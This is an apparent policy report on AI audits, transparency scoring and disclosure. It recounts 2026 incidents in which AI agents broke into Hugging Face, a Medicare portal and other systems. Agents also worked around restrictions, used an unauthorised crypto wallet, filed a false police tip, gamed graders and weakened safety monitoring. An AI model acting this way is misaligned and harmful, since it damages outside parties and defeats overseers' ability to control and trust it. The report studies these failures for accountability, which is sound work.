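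Unlike California, Illinois requires frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, also sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Such an auditor could have asked OpenAI for its missing risk tiers without a nonprofit first noticing the omission. The Coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to the bill's wording, compares these auditors to the accounting firms that check company finances.

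Financial auditors, however, work from detailed accounting standards, while an AI auditor may have little more than the developer's own framework. An audit against that framework would probably catch a developer that broke its commitments, but a developer that commits to little can pass easily, as Google did when its privacy assessments measured it against its own goals.

California is working on rules for AI auditors before deciding whether to require audits. The Coalition reports that SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene groups to write standards for AI auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. These measures could prevent some of the poor work that followed Local Law 144, which created demand for audits before anyone had settled what a good audit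 was.

### Whether scoring transparency increases it

Before any of these laws existed, researchers at Stanford and other universities tried to encourage disclosure by scoring it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a developer one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover topics such as training data, computing power, risk tests and how people use the model. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, so transparency appears to have improved briefly and then fallen sharply.

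Much of the movement in scores comes from changes to the index. In 2023 the researchers chose ten developers and searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they kept the same indicators but asked developers to submit reports, and scored the 14 that agreed. Companies with little to disclose had a reason to decline. In 2025 the researchers revised the indicators, adding some on how developers acquire data, monitor their models and track the models' use. They also scored companies that had not submitted a report, and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

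Six developers appear in all three editions, so their scores give a fairer comparison.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of every developer scored | 37 | 58 | 40 |

Nine developers were in both of the last two editions, and their average fell by about 6 points, from 55 to 49, while the overall average fell by about 17. Most of the overall fall therefore came from the change of companies. The five that left had averaged 63 in 2024, and the four that replaced them averaged 22. The remaining fall of 6 points could reflect greater secrecy, harder new indicators or both. The new indicators cannot be the whole explanation, since IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, a company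 that sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is also too large to attribute to the new indicators with any confidence.

The best evidence that scoring increases transparency comes from 2024, when developers preparing reports for the index disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of nearly 17 indicators. The request for a report clearly prompted much of this, although participating developers were probably the most willing to be open. The effect does not seem to have lasted everywhere. The 2025 edition suggests that the largest AI companies do enough to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

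The index can't show whether SB 53 has made developers more open, because the 2025 edition came out in December, just before the law took effect. An edition covering 2026 would allow a first comparison, but only a partial one, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose their training data or computing power, two areas where the 2025 edition found them especially secretive. A separate California law now requires them to publish some information about their data.

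Higher transparency scores would not show that models had become safer either. A developer earns a point for disclosing how much energy it used to train a model, whatever the amount, and can earn one for describing a risk it has done little to reduce. A company can improve its score by publishing another document, whereas Gender Shades measured errors, so a company could improve its result only by changing its product or how it counted the errors.

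## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and what their disclosure changed

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly got into computer systems without permission. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task by taking actions, such as browsing, running code or sending messages.) In most known cases, OpenAI or Anthropic was training or testing the model. The companies published many of these cases voluntarily, since California's reporting duty did not cover even the hack of Hugging Face. The incidents therefore give a fair idea of what disclosure can achieve when the law requires little of it, though only for events that someone detected.

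### How the main incidents came to light

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first warning to late May, when one of the company's teams saw an agent reach the internet from an environment that should have been closed. On 4 July, heavy use by agents brought down an internal software service. The managers who handled the outage did not know how significant the May incident was. OpenAI rebuilt the service by 8 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests, and agents reached the internet again the same day.

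The agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July. On 21 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public that its models were responsible. It stopped the tests, quarantined the main model involved and delayed some of its training.

The breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, took much longer to surface. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The company had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and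 test runs, but it did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September.

OpenAI sent that warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Of the 92 days between the breach and the prime minister's office hearing about it, up to 54 passed before OpenAI knew, at least 29 passed while OpenAI knew but had not told the agency, and nine passed inside the Australian government. Better monitoring would have shortened the first delay. The second is harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew about the breach and only had to send an email.

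Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Hollingworth reported that the company's agents might have compromised three other government systems in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

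According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company found its first cases by checking old tests, a review it began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day when it found signs of trouble, and by 24 July it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations, the first in April. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data.

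Anthropic initially considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, where a model acts in ways its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. Its later assessment was less reassuring. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic altered the record of one incident to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model had also attacked a real software project during a July test by the UK AI Security Institute.

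In October Anthropic published more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

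| Who was affected | When it happened | When the company noticed | When those affected heard | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 July | 21 July | OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the model |
| Services Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | The agency began repairing its portal |
| Three organisations that Claude breached | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests |
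| Philadelphia police | July | Within about two months | About two months later | Anthropic suspended live internet access in internal evaluations |

Outsiders rarely noticed these incidents for themselves. Hugging Face did, but neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had detected the intrusion. A company that accidentally breaches someone else's system may therefore be the only party that can start the process of holding it accountable.

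### The wiki posts and OpenAI's 19 cases

OpenAI did not always disclose what it knew. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public, and it promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

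In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had handled the Hugging Face hack as a security incident because it affected another company's security. It had regarded the wiki posts as misalignment similar to examples it had already shared. That explains why it treated those two cases differently, but not why it waited about a month in the Medicare case, which was plainly a breach of somebody else's security.

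OpenAI published its first six reports under the new rules on 16 September. Fried and Sabin (2026) note in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that it also began introducing a process for staff to report problems internally. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* lists what the rules cover, including unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. Any employee can propose a case for publication. If people disagree, a safety group inside the company decides, and no outsider has a vote.

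By 16 October the list had grown to 19 cases, dating from January to 6 October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case that OpenAI rated critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In another, a model paid for something on 26 June with cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

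In both cases, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether its actions were ethical, and the model then went ahead. An automated grader, an AI model that scores other models' work, marked some of the answers in the hospital case as correct, and training makes behaviour that earns a good score more likely. Forlini cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argued that cheating is rewarded whenever the scoring program fails to notice it. The 6 October case also involved a grader, which tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. ABC News reported that on 20 October OpenAI described two more cases in which agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

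### The US task force's first action

The federal government left disclosure mostly to the companies until October, when, according to a State Department spokesman, a test model at Anthropic submitted visa applications. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that President Trump's new Super Intelligence Task Force responded with its first action, telling AI companies to report and immediately remedy any rogue behaviour by their products.

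On paper this goes further than California's law, which requires developers to report a serious incident but not to fix its cause. However, how much a task force's instruction constrains a company depends on the penalty for ignoring it. "Rogue behaviour" is also a loose term. If it includes every attempt by a model to get round a restriction during training, the companies could send the government more reports than anyone could read. The government may miss early warnings, though, if the term covers only harm to outsiders. The European Commission, which has a law to enforce, reportedly plans formal investigations of both companies.

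### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI announced a first round of changes on 18 August. It had paused some training of its next public model for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule requiring staff to halt a process if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about it was false.

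On 20 September an agent in training got online and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes, and someone began investigating three minutes later. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). Either the 30-minute rule did not yet apply to that run or staff failed to follow it.

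The company then suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

OpenAI set out its current rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), frontier models now train without an internet connection, behind several separate barriers. The company tests these barriers by having its strongest models continually try to break through them. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

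OpenAI can also stop any research job from one place. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Most of the two-and-a-half-hour delay in September came before anyone gave an effective order to stop, and a faster switch would not have shortened that part. The automatic stop is probably the more important change, provided the monitoring detects the problem.

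The isolation also applies only to research. Once a model passes a safety review, OpenAI's staff can use it for ordinary work, with access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on monitoring. Yet the same document says that, during research, OpenAI cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Safety therefore depends heavily on the review between the two stages, which OpenAI conducts itself.

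Anthropic introduced software that monitors for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting online. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the software blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. In October the company also suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which makes it harder to assess models that will browse the web for customers.

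### Whether disclosure caused the changes

Anthropic's July review would almost certainly not have happened when it did without OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic gives the announcement as its reason, began the review within two days, and searched for the same kind of failure. The earliest of its own incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months. OpenAI's disclosure thus led Anthropic to stop a set of dangerous tests and warn the organisations it had harmed, which makes the disclosure a constraint in the full sense. Johnson similarly found that a press release about one employer improved safety at others nearby, although Anthropic was checking for past harm as well as preventing more.

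Outside exposure also explains OpenAI's reporting rules, since the company promised them the day after news of the wiki posts broke. But those rules mainly changed what OpenAI publishes. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that expanding existing laws would be a more durable solution.

OpenAI's technical changes mostly began with its own discoveries. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face hack, reported that the company had paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that pre-release tests had missed. The September pause also began on the day OpenAI's monitoring detected an agent online, before the public could have reacted.

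Publicity may still have affected how much OpenAI did. By September it had publicly promised stricter rules and California's attorney general was investigating it, so resuming training the next morning would have been hard to defend. Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July may also have helped OpenAI understand its own alert, since OpenAI connected the two within a day. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long that would have taken without the announcement.

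Anthropic's suspension of internet access is harder to classify. The company announced it together with the cases that prompted it, so it was not responding to public anger about them. But it could easily have foreseen that anger, and a company that expects to publish its mistakes has a reason to have a remedy ready. Such deterrence seems quite plausible here, but outsiders could not tell whether it influenced the company or whether the company suspended access simply because that was sensible.

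### Whether the fixes held

OpenAI's first fix for the problem behind the Hugging Face hack failed within hours. In early July the company treated the failure of its software service as a security fault, closed the route it knew about and restarted the tests with the same model. It did not address why agents kept looking for a way out. The team that had seen the warning signs in May might have pointed this out if the people in charge of the repair had understood what the team had seen.

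The August changes helped but did not solve the problem. An agent still got online in September, but OpenAI's monitoring detected it within 15 minutes. In the Hugging Face case, 54 days passed between the first recorded instance of unintended internet access, on 26 May, and the alert that exposed the incident, on 19 July. The September incident also did far less harm, as far as anyone knows. The faster detection is probably the best evidence that the summer's disclosures and investigations led to useful changes.

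Cutting off the agents' internet access should prevent most repeats of the September incident. It does less to prevent cases like those OpenAI disclosed in October, in which agents interfered with the company's grading and monitoring. The harm is different from that of a break-in at another organisation, but it has some of the same causes, and the interference threatens the systems OpenAI depends on to detect other problems.

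It is too early to conclude that the latest rules have worked. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach and more than two months to find the cryptocurrency payment. If its monitoring missed something similar in November, the public might not learn of it until well into 2027. No new incident like the Hugging Face one has been reported, which is encouraging, but it will be stronger evidence if that is still true in six months.

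### Why the number of reports rose

The number of published cases rose from six in mid-September to 19 a month later, but most of the incidents had happened months earlier. OpenAI found many of them by reviewing old records with better monitoring, and it published them because it had new rules for doing so. In 2025, a model that invented data during training would not have made the news. The increase therefore does not show that agents were misbehaving three times as often.

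However, searching more transcripts does not always turn up many more cases. After its July review, Anthropic extended its search to 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. This raised the number of incidents of that type from three to four, all in tests built by the same outside firm, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. The first review had presumably covered the riskiest tests. The result suggests that break-ins by Claude were rare and had a fairly specific cause, although Anthropic's October report shows that a broader definition of misbehaviour produces a longer list.

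There is also evidence of a real increase. When OpenAI applied its improved monitoring to a training run that had contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face hack, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents became more common as the run went on. Changes in reporting can't explain this, because the company examined the whole run afterwards with the same methods. But this is only one run, and OpenAI chose it because things had gone wrong, so it is weak evidence about models in general.

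A falling count could be misleading too. Companies find many of these incidents by reading the model's written reasoning, and Fortune reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra found a substantial decline in how much that reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour. If later models' reasoning reveals less, a company could publish fewer incidents because it is missing more of them. A rate, such as incidents per million runs, would be more useful than a count, provided it was measured with the same definition and monitoring each time. Anthropic came close to providing one in July, when it disclosed that six of its 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, had reached a real organisation's systems.

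### What aviation does with incident reports

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. The company hoped these documents would eventually approach the evidence-based safety arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous.

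Aviation's system for learning from incidents may be more immediately useful. In the United States, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. They generally avoid a penalty for an unintentional breach if they report it within ten days. NASA removes the names and looks for problems that recur across airlines. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately and recommends changes. The Federal Aviation Administration can then require a repair on every aircraft of the same type, including those that have never had a problem.

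The AI incidents share causes that a similar body could look for, including tasks that the model cannot complete. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test that led to the Hugging Face hack, and that these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with each other. Two of Anthropic's three July incidents also began when Claude could not reach the imaginary target it was meant to attack and went looking elsewhere. Developers could check that their tests are solvable, or reward models for reporting that they are stuck, but no regulator has required all developers to do either.

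Compulsory fixes can also fail if they address the wrong cause. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, American regulators ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions for handling the fault but let the aircraft keep flying with the same software. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after a second one crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, and they did not allow it back into service in the United States until Boeing had changed the software. OpenAI made a similar mistake, on a much smaller scale, with its repair in early July.

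Someone therefore has to return after the fix and check it. The nearest equivalent so far is a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face hack by two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published the same day as OpenAI's account (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has discussed a similar review with METR. These reviews examine what went wrong, but the groups cannot force a company to let them back in to see whether the fix works. OpenAI's promise to stop a model within 35 seconds would be a good place to start, because an inspector could test it by asking the company to stop a job and timing it, without seeing any secret research.

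## The White House accord and auditors paid by the companies they audit

METR and Redwood Research could analyse the Hugging Face hack only because OpenAI gave them access. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies promised to make outside access routine by signing an accord with President Trump. Each company will hire an external auditor to check its safety controls. The accord sets no penalty for breaking this promise, and each company will apparently choose and pay its own auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors too, and a randomised trial there found that this arrangement worked badly.

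### What the six companies promised

Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord's name refers to AI in general, because Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not hack or get into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them and ensure that the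 company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" into law eventually (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). The companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had already promised to (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026).

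The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met Trump's AI task force. Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would put technical controls in place. It also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board committee is weaker, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the December deadline.

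These dates are useful because outsiders can check whether companies meet them. On 1 January a reporter can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But a company can meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

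### What the accord leaves open

Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If it didn't design its monitoring to notice an agent going online, monitoring that misses such an agent is still operating as intended. A good auditor would point out the gap anyway, but the company could reply that the contract didn't cover it. Google's privacy assessments had the same weakness.

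The published terms don't guarantee the auditor any particular access. One auditor might read training logs and interview the staff who handled an incident, while another works from documents the company chose. The terms also do not appear to require a company to publish the auditor's report or send it to the government. If the auditor finds a serious fault, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it, but the company can keep training or selling the model in the meantime, and no outsider has to confirm the fix.

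The committee may also be less independent than it sounds. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors he is unhappy with. A committee of outside directors can still embarrass a chief executive by resigning, which gives it some influence, but it cannot easily overrule one who controls the company.

Desai (2026) makes a related criticism in *Schellman CEO*. The accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses. Her remedies, including minimum qualifications and accreditation where appropriate, would probably bring business to firms like hers and might exclude a small research group that understands the models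 better. Her description of the gap is still correct, as readers can confirm from the accord's two pages.

Breaking the promise might carry some legal risk even without a penalty in the accord. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as consumer deception, and could try the same argument against a company that announced an audit and never had one. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken such a vague promise by hiring a weak auditor.

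### How payment can distort an audit

An auditor that depends on a client for its income has a reason not to upset the client. It can avoid doing so by agreeing to a narrower test, accepting a doubtful explanation or describing a bad result gently, and it seldom has to lie or take a bribe. An auditor that refuses to make these concessions may lose the contract to one that will, so over time lenient auditors can win more of the work even if most auditors are honest.

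A company can also benefit from choosing among honest auditors. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and any one auditor has a 20% chance of missing it and giving a clean report. If the company quietly hires four auditors and uses only the most favourable report, its chance of a clean report rises to 59%, provided the auditors' mistakes are independent (the chance that all four find the fault is 0.8⁴, or 41%). The accord does not appear to forbid this, though the cost and the risk of leaks would discourage it.

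Auditors' need for a good reputation, the usual defence of company-paid audits, does restrain them, since nobody will buy a certificate from a firm known to certify anything. But this restraint has failed before. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a valuable reputation when it approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

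Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. It banned auditors of public companies from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made a committee of each company's independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. It also set up a national board to inspect the auditors' work. The AI accord has a similar committee, but its stated job is to receive the auditor's reports, not to choose the auditor. The accord doesn't ban auditors from doing other work for the client or set up a body to inspect their audits.

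### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, following a court case about pollution, the more polluting factories in Gujarat, one of India's most industrialised states, have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who sampled its emissions and reported the readings to the state's pollution regulator. The law set a limit for each pollutant, and the regulator could order a factory to close or its electricity to be cut off.

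For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years. The others kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new rules, each factory got an auditor at random, so it couldn't pick a lenient one, and an auditor couldn't win repeat business by being lenient. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the remeasured ones.

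Auditors working under the old system often reported false readings. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, but the re-checks showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where a factory would pass without looking implausibly clean.

The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This strongly suggests that the old system's problem was its incentives, not a shortage of competent or decent people.

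Accurate reports might not have reduced pollution, so the researchers also measured emissions at the end of the trial. Factories under the new rules emitted an average of 0.21 standard deviations less. A standard deviation measures how much the factories differed from one another, so this was a modest change for a typical factory. The worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

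The fall in pollution shows that the new audit rules constrained the factories, and the evidence for this is better than for any of the AI cases. A lottery decided which half of the factories got the new rules, so the other half show fairly well what would have happened without them. The trial's main limitation is that it changed several things together, so it can't establish how much assigning auditors at random would have achieved without the central pool or the re-checks. A government that copied only the cheapest part might get a smaller reduction in pollution.

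### What carries over to AI

An AI company that chooses and pays its auditor has the same power over it as a Gujarati factory had, and perhaps more, because there are only a few frontier developers and losing one as a client could ruin a small auditor. AI companies are much more prominent than those factories, so a false report may be more likely to be exposed. But hiring a well-regarded auditor does not fully solve the conflict of interest, because in Gujarat the same people behaved differently depending on who paid them.

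Re-checking is harder to copy in AI audits. Two competent engineers who measure the weight of dust per cubic metre of a chimney's gas should get similar results, but nobody has an equivalent unit for the danger of a frontier model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. If two auditors disagree about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the second is not necessarily right, so paying auditors to agree with the re-check might only teach them to guess its result.

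There is also no legal limit for most of these dangers. An auditor in Gujarat could write that a factory was over the limit, and everyone knew what that meant. An AI auditor can report that a model succeeded at 30% of a set of hacking tasks, but the company, the auditor and the public may all draw different conclusions.

However, much of what the accord's auditors are supposed to examine can be checked objectively, as a chimney's emissions can. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether its training environment is cut off from the internet, and whether its incident log matches its records. A second team could repeat a sample of these checks, and a regulator could pay auditors according to how well their results agreed with the second team's. Re-checks have already worked on AI systems where there was an agreed measure. For example, the Gender Shades re-audit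 found a much higher error rate than IBM had announced.

The effect on pollution depended on a regulator that could close factories, and the accord has no equivalent. If the six companies adopted Gujarat's payment system, their audits would probably become more honest, but each company could still ignore the findings.

### The alternatives compared

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists several other proposed designs, including licensed private verifiers, a single testing body and evaluators who work inside the companies. It warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. The table compares the main proposals with the accord and the Gujarat reform. Some entries depend on details that a law would have to settle.

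| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | What access the auditor gets | Who can act on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Apparently the company | Apparently the company | Unspecified | The company and its board |
| Evaluators inside companies | The company or the government | The company or the government | Continuous, including during training | The company, and the government if a law allows |
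| FRONTIER Act | The company, from a licensed list | Apparently the company | Unredacted material | The company, and federal and state authorities |
| Industry standards body | The body | Its members, through fees | Whatever the members agree to | The body, if it can punish members |
| Graded assurance levels | Compatible with any method | Compatible with any method | Deeper at each level | Whoever relies on the grade |
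| Gujarat reform | A lottery | A central pool | Samples taken at the factory | The pollution regulator |

### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the law should place evaluators inside frontier companies. His plan also included compulsory risk assessments and outside testing.

The main attraction is timing, since most of the agent incidents of 2026 happened while models were in training or testing, long before an annual auditor would have seen them. At OpenAI, an evaluator who talked to both the team that saw the warning signs in May and the managers who handled the July outage might have connected the two. This is speculative, because OpenAI's own employees had the same opportunity and missed it.

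One objection is that a company could use redaction to hide embarrassing findings. An evaluator who sees everything will write reports full of trade secrets and security details, and the company will have good reasons to remove some of them before anyone else reads the report. Outsiders can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contained that kind of detail or something merely embarrassing. SB 53 relies on developers to explain their own redactions. A better safeguard would be to send the full report to a government office and let the evaluator object publicly to any redaction that changed the report's meaning.

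The other objection is capture, a word that people use for two problems. Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there. American nuclear regulators face this risk with the resident inspectors they station at power plants, and they limit how long an inspector can stay at one site. Those inspectors work for the government, whereas an evaluator on the AI company's payroll would also have the conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had.

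David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, used the term "regulatory capture" in a different sense when he applied it to Amodei's plan, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that large companies shape rules to suit themselves and burden their competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic could afford to host a team of evaluators much more easily than a start-up. But it is a stronger argument for exempting small developers, which a law can do with a revenue threshold, than for leaving the largest ones alone.

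### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress has such a threshold. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill covers frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and places heavier duties on those above $5 billion, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation.

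*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would require each of the largest developers to retain an "independent verification organization", which the government would license and oversee. The bill defines an assessment as a review of whether the developer's safety framework, governance and monitoring are adequate. Verifiers would have to judge whether a developer's controls reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which is more demanding than checking that the controls do what the company intended, as auditors do under the accord. Someone would still have to define an acceptable level, and a vague definition could leave verifiers as free to be lenient as the laboratories that only had to "consider" the limits of their DNA software.

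The bill is also much firmer on access and enforcement. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the verifier would have unredacted access, and developers that broke the disclosure and reporting rules could face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost up to $365 million, or 7.3% of revenue for a company at the $5 billion threshold. SB 53's maximum penalty is tiny by comparison. State attorneys general who opted in could also enforce the penalties, so a company could not rely on a friendly administration in Washington to avoid them.

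The bill does less about payment. A developer that has to "retain" a verifier will presumably choose one from the licensed list and pay its fees. PolicyRisk mentions conflict-of-interest rules, which might at least stop a verifier from auditing controls it helped to design. But Gujarat's auditors also needed the regulator's approval, and under the old system this did not keep them honest. The threat of losing a licence works only if somebody discovers bad work. The government would therefore need skilled staff of its own to repeat some of the verifiers' checks, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

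Companies have reacted differently. OpenAI backed only parts of the bill, but its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the independent audits in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had never before supported a federal requirement of this kind. An earlier draft met resistance, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime". Frequent audits and data-sharing cost money and create new ways for secrets to leak, though a company with $5 billion in revenue can afford precautions.

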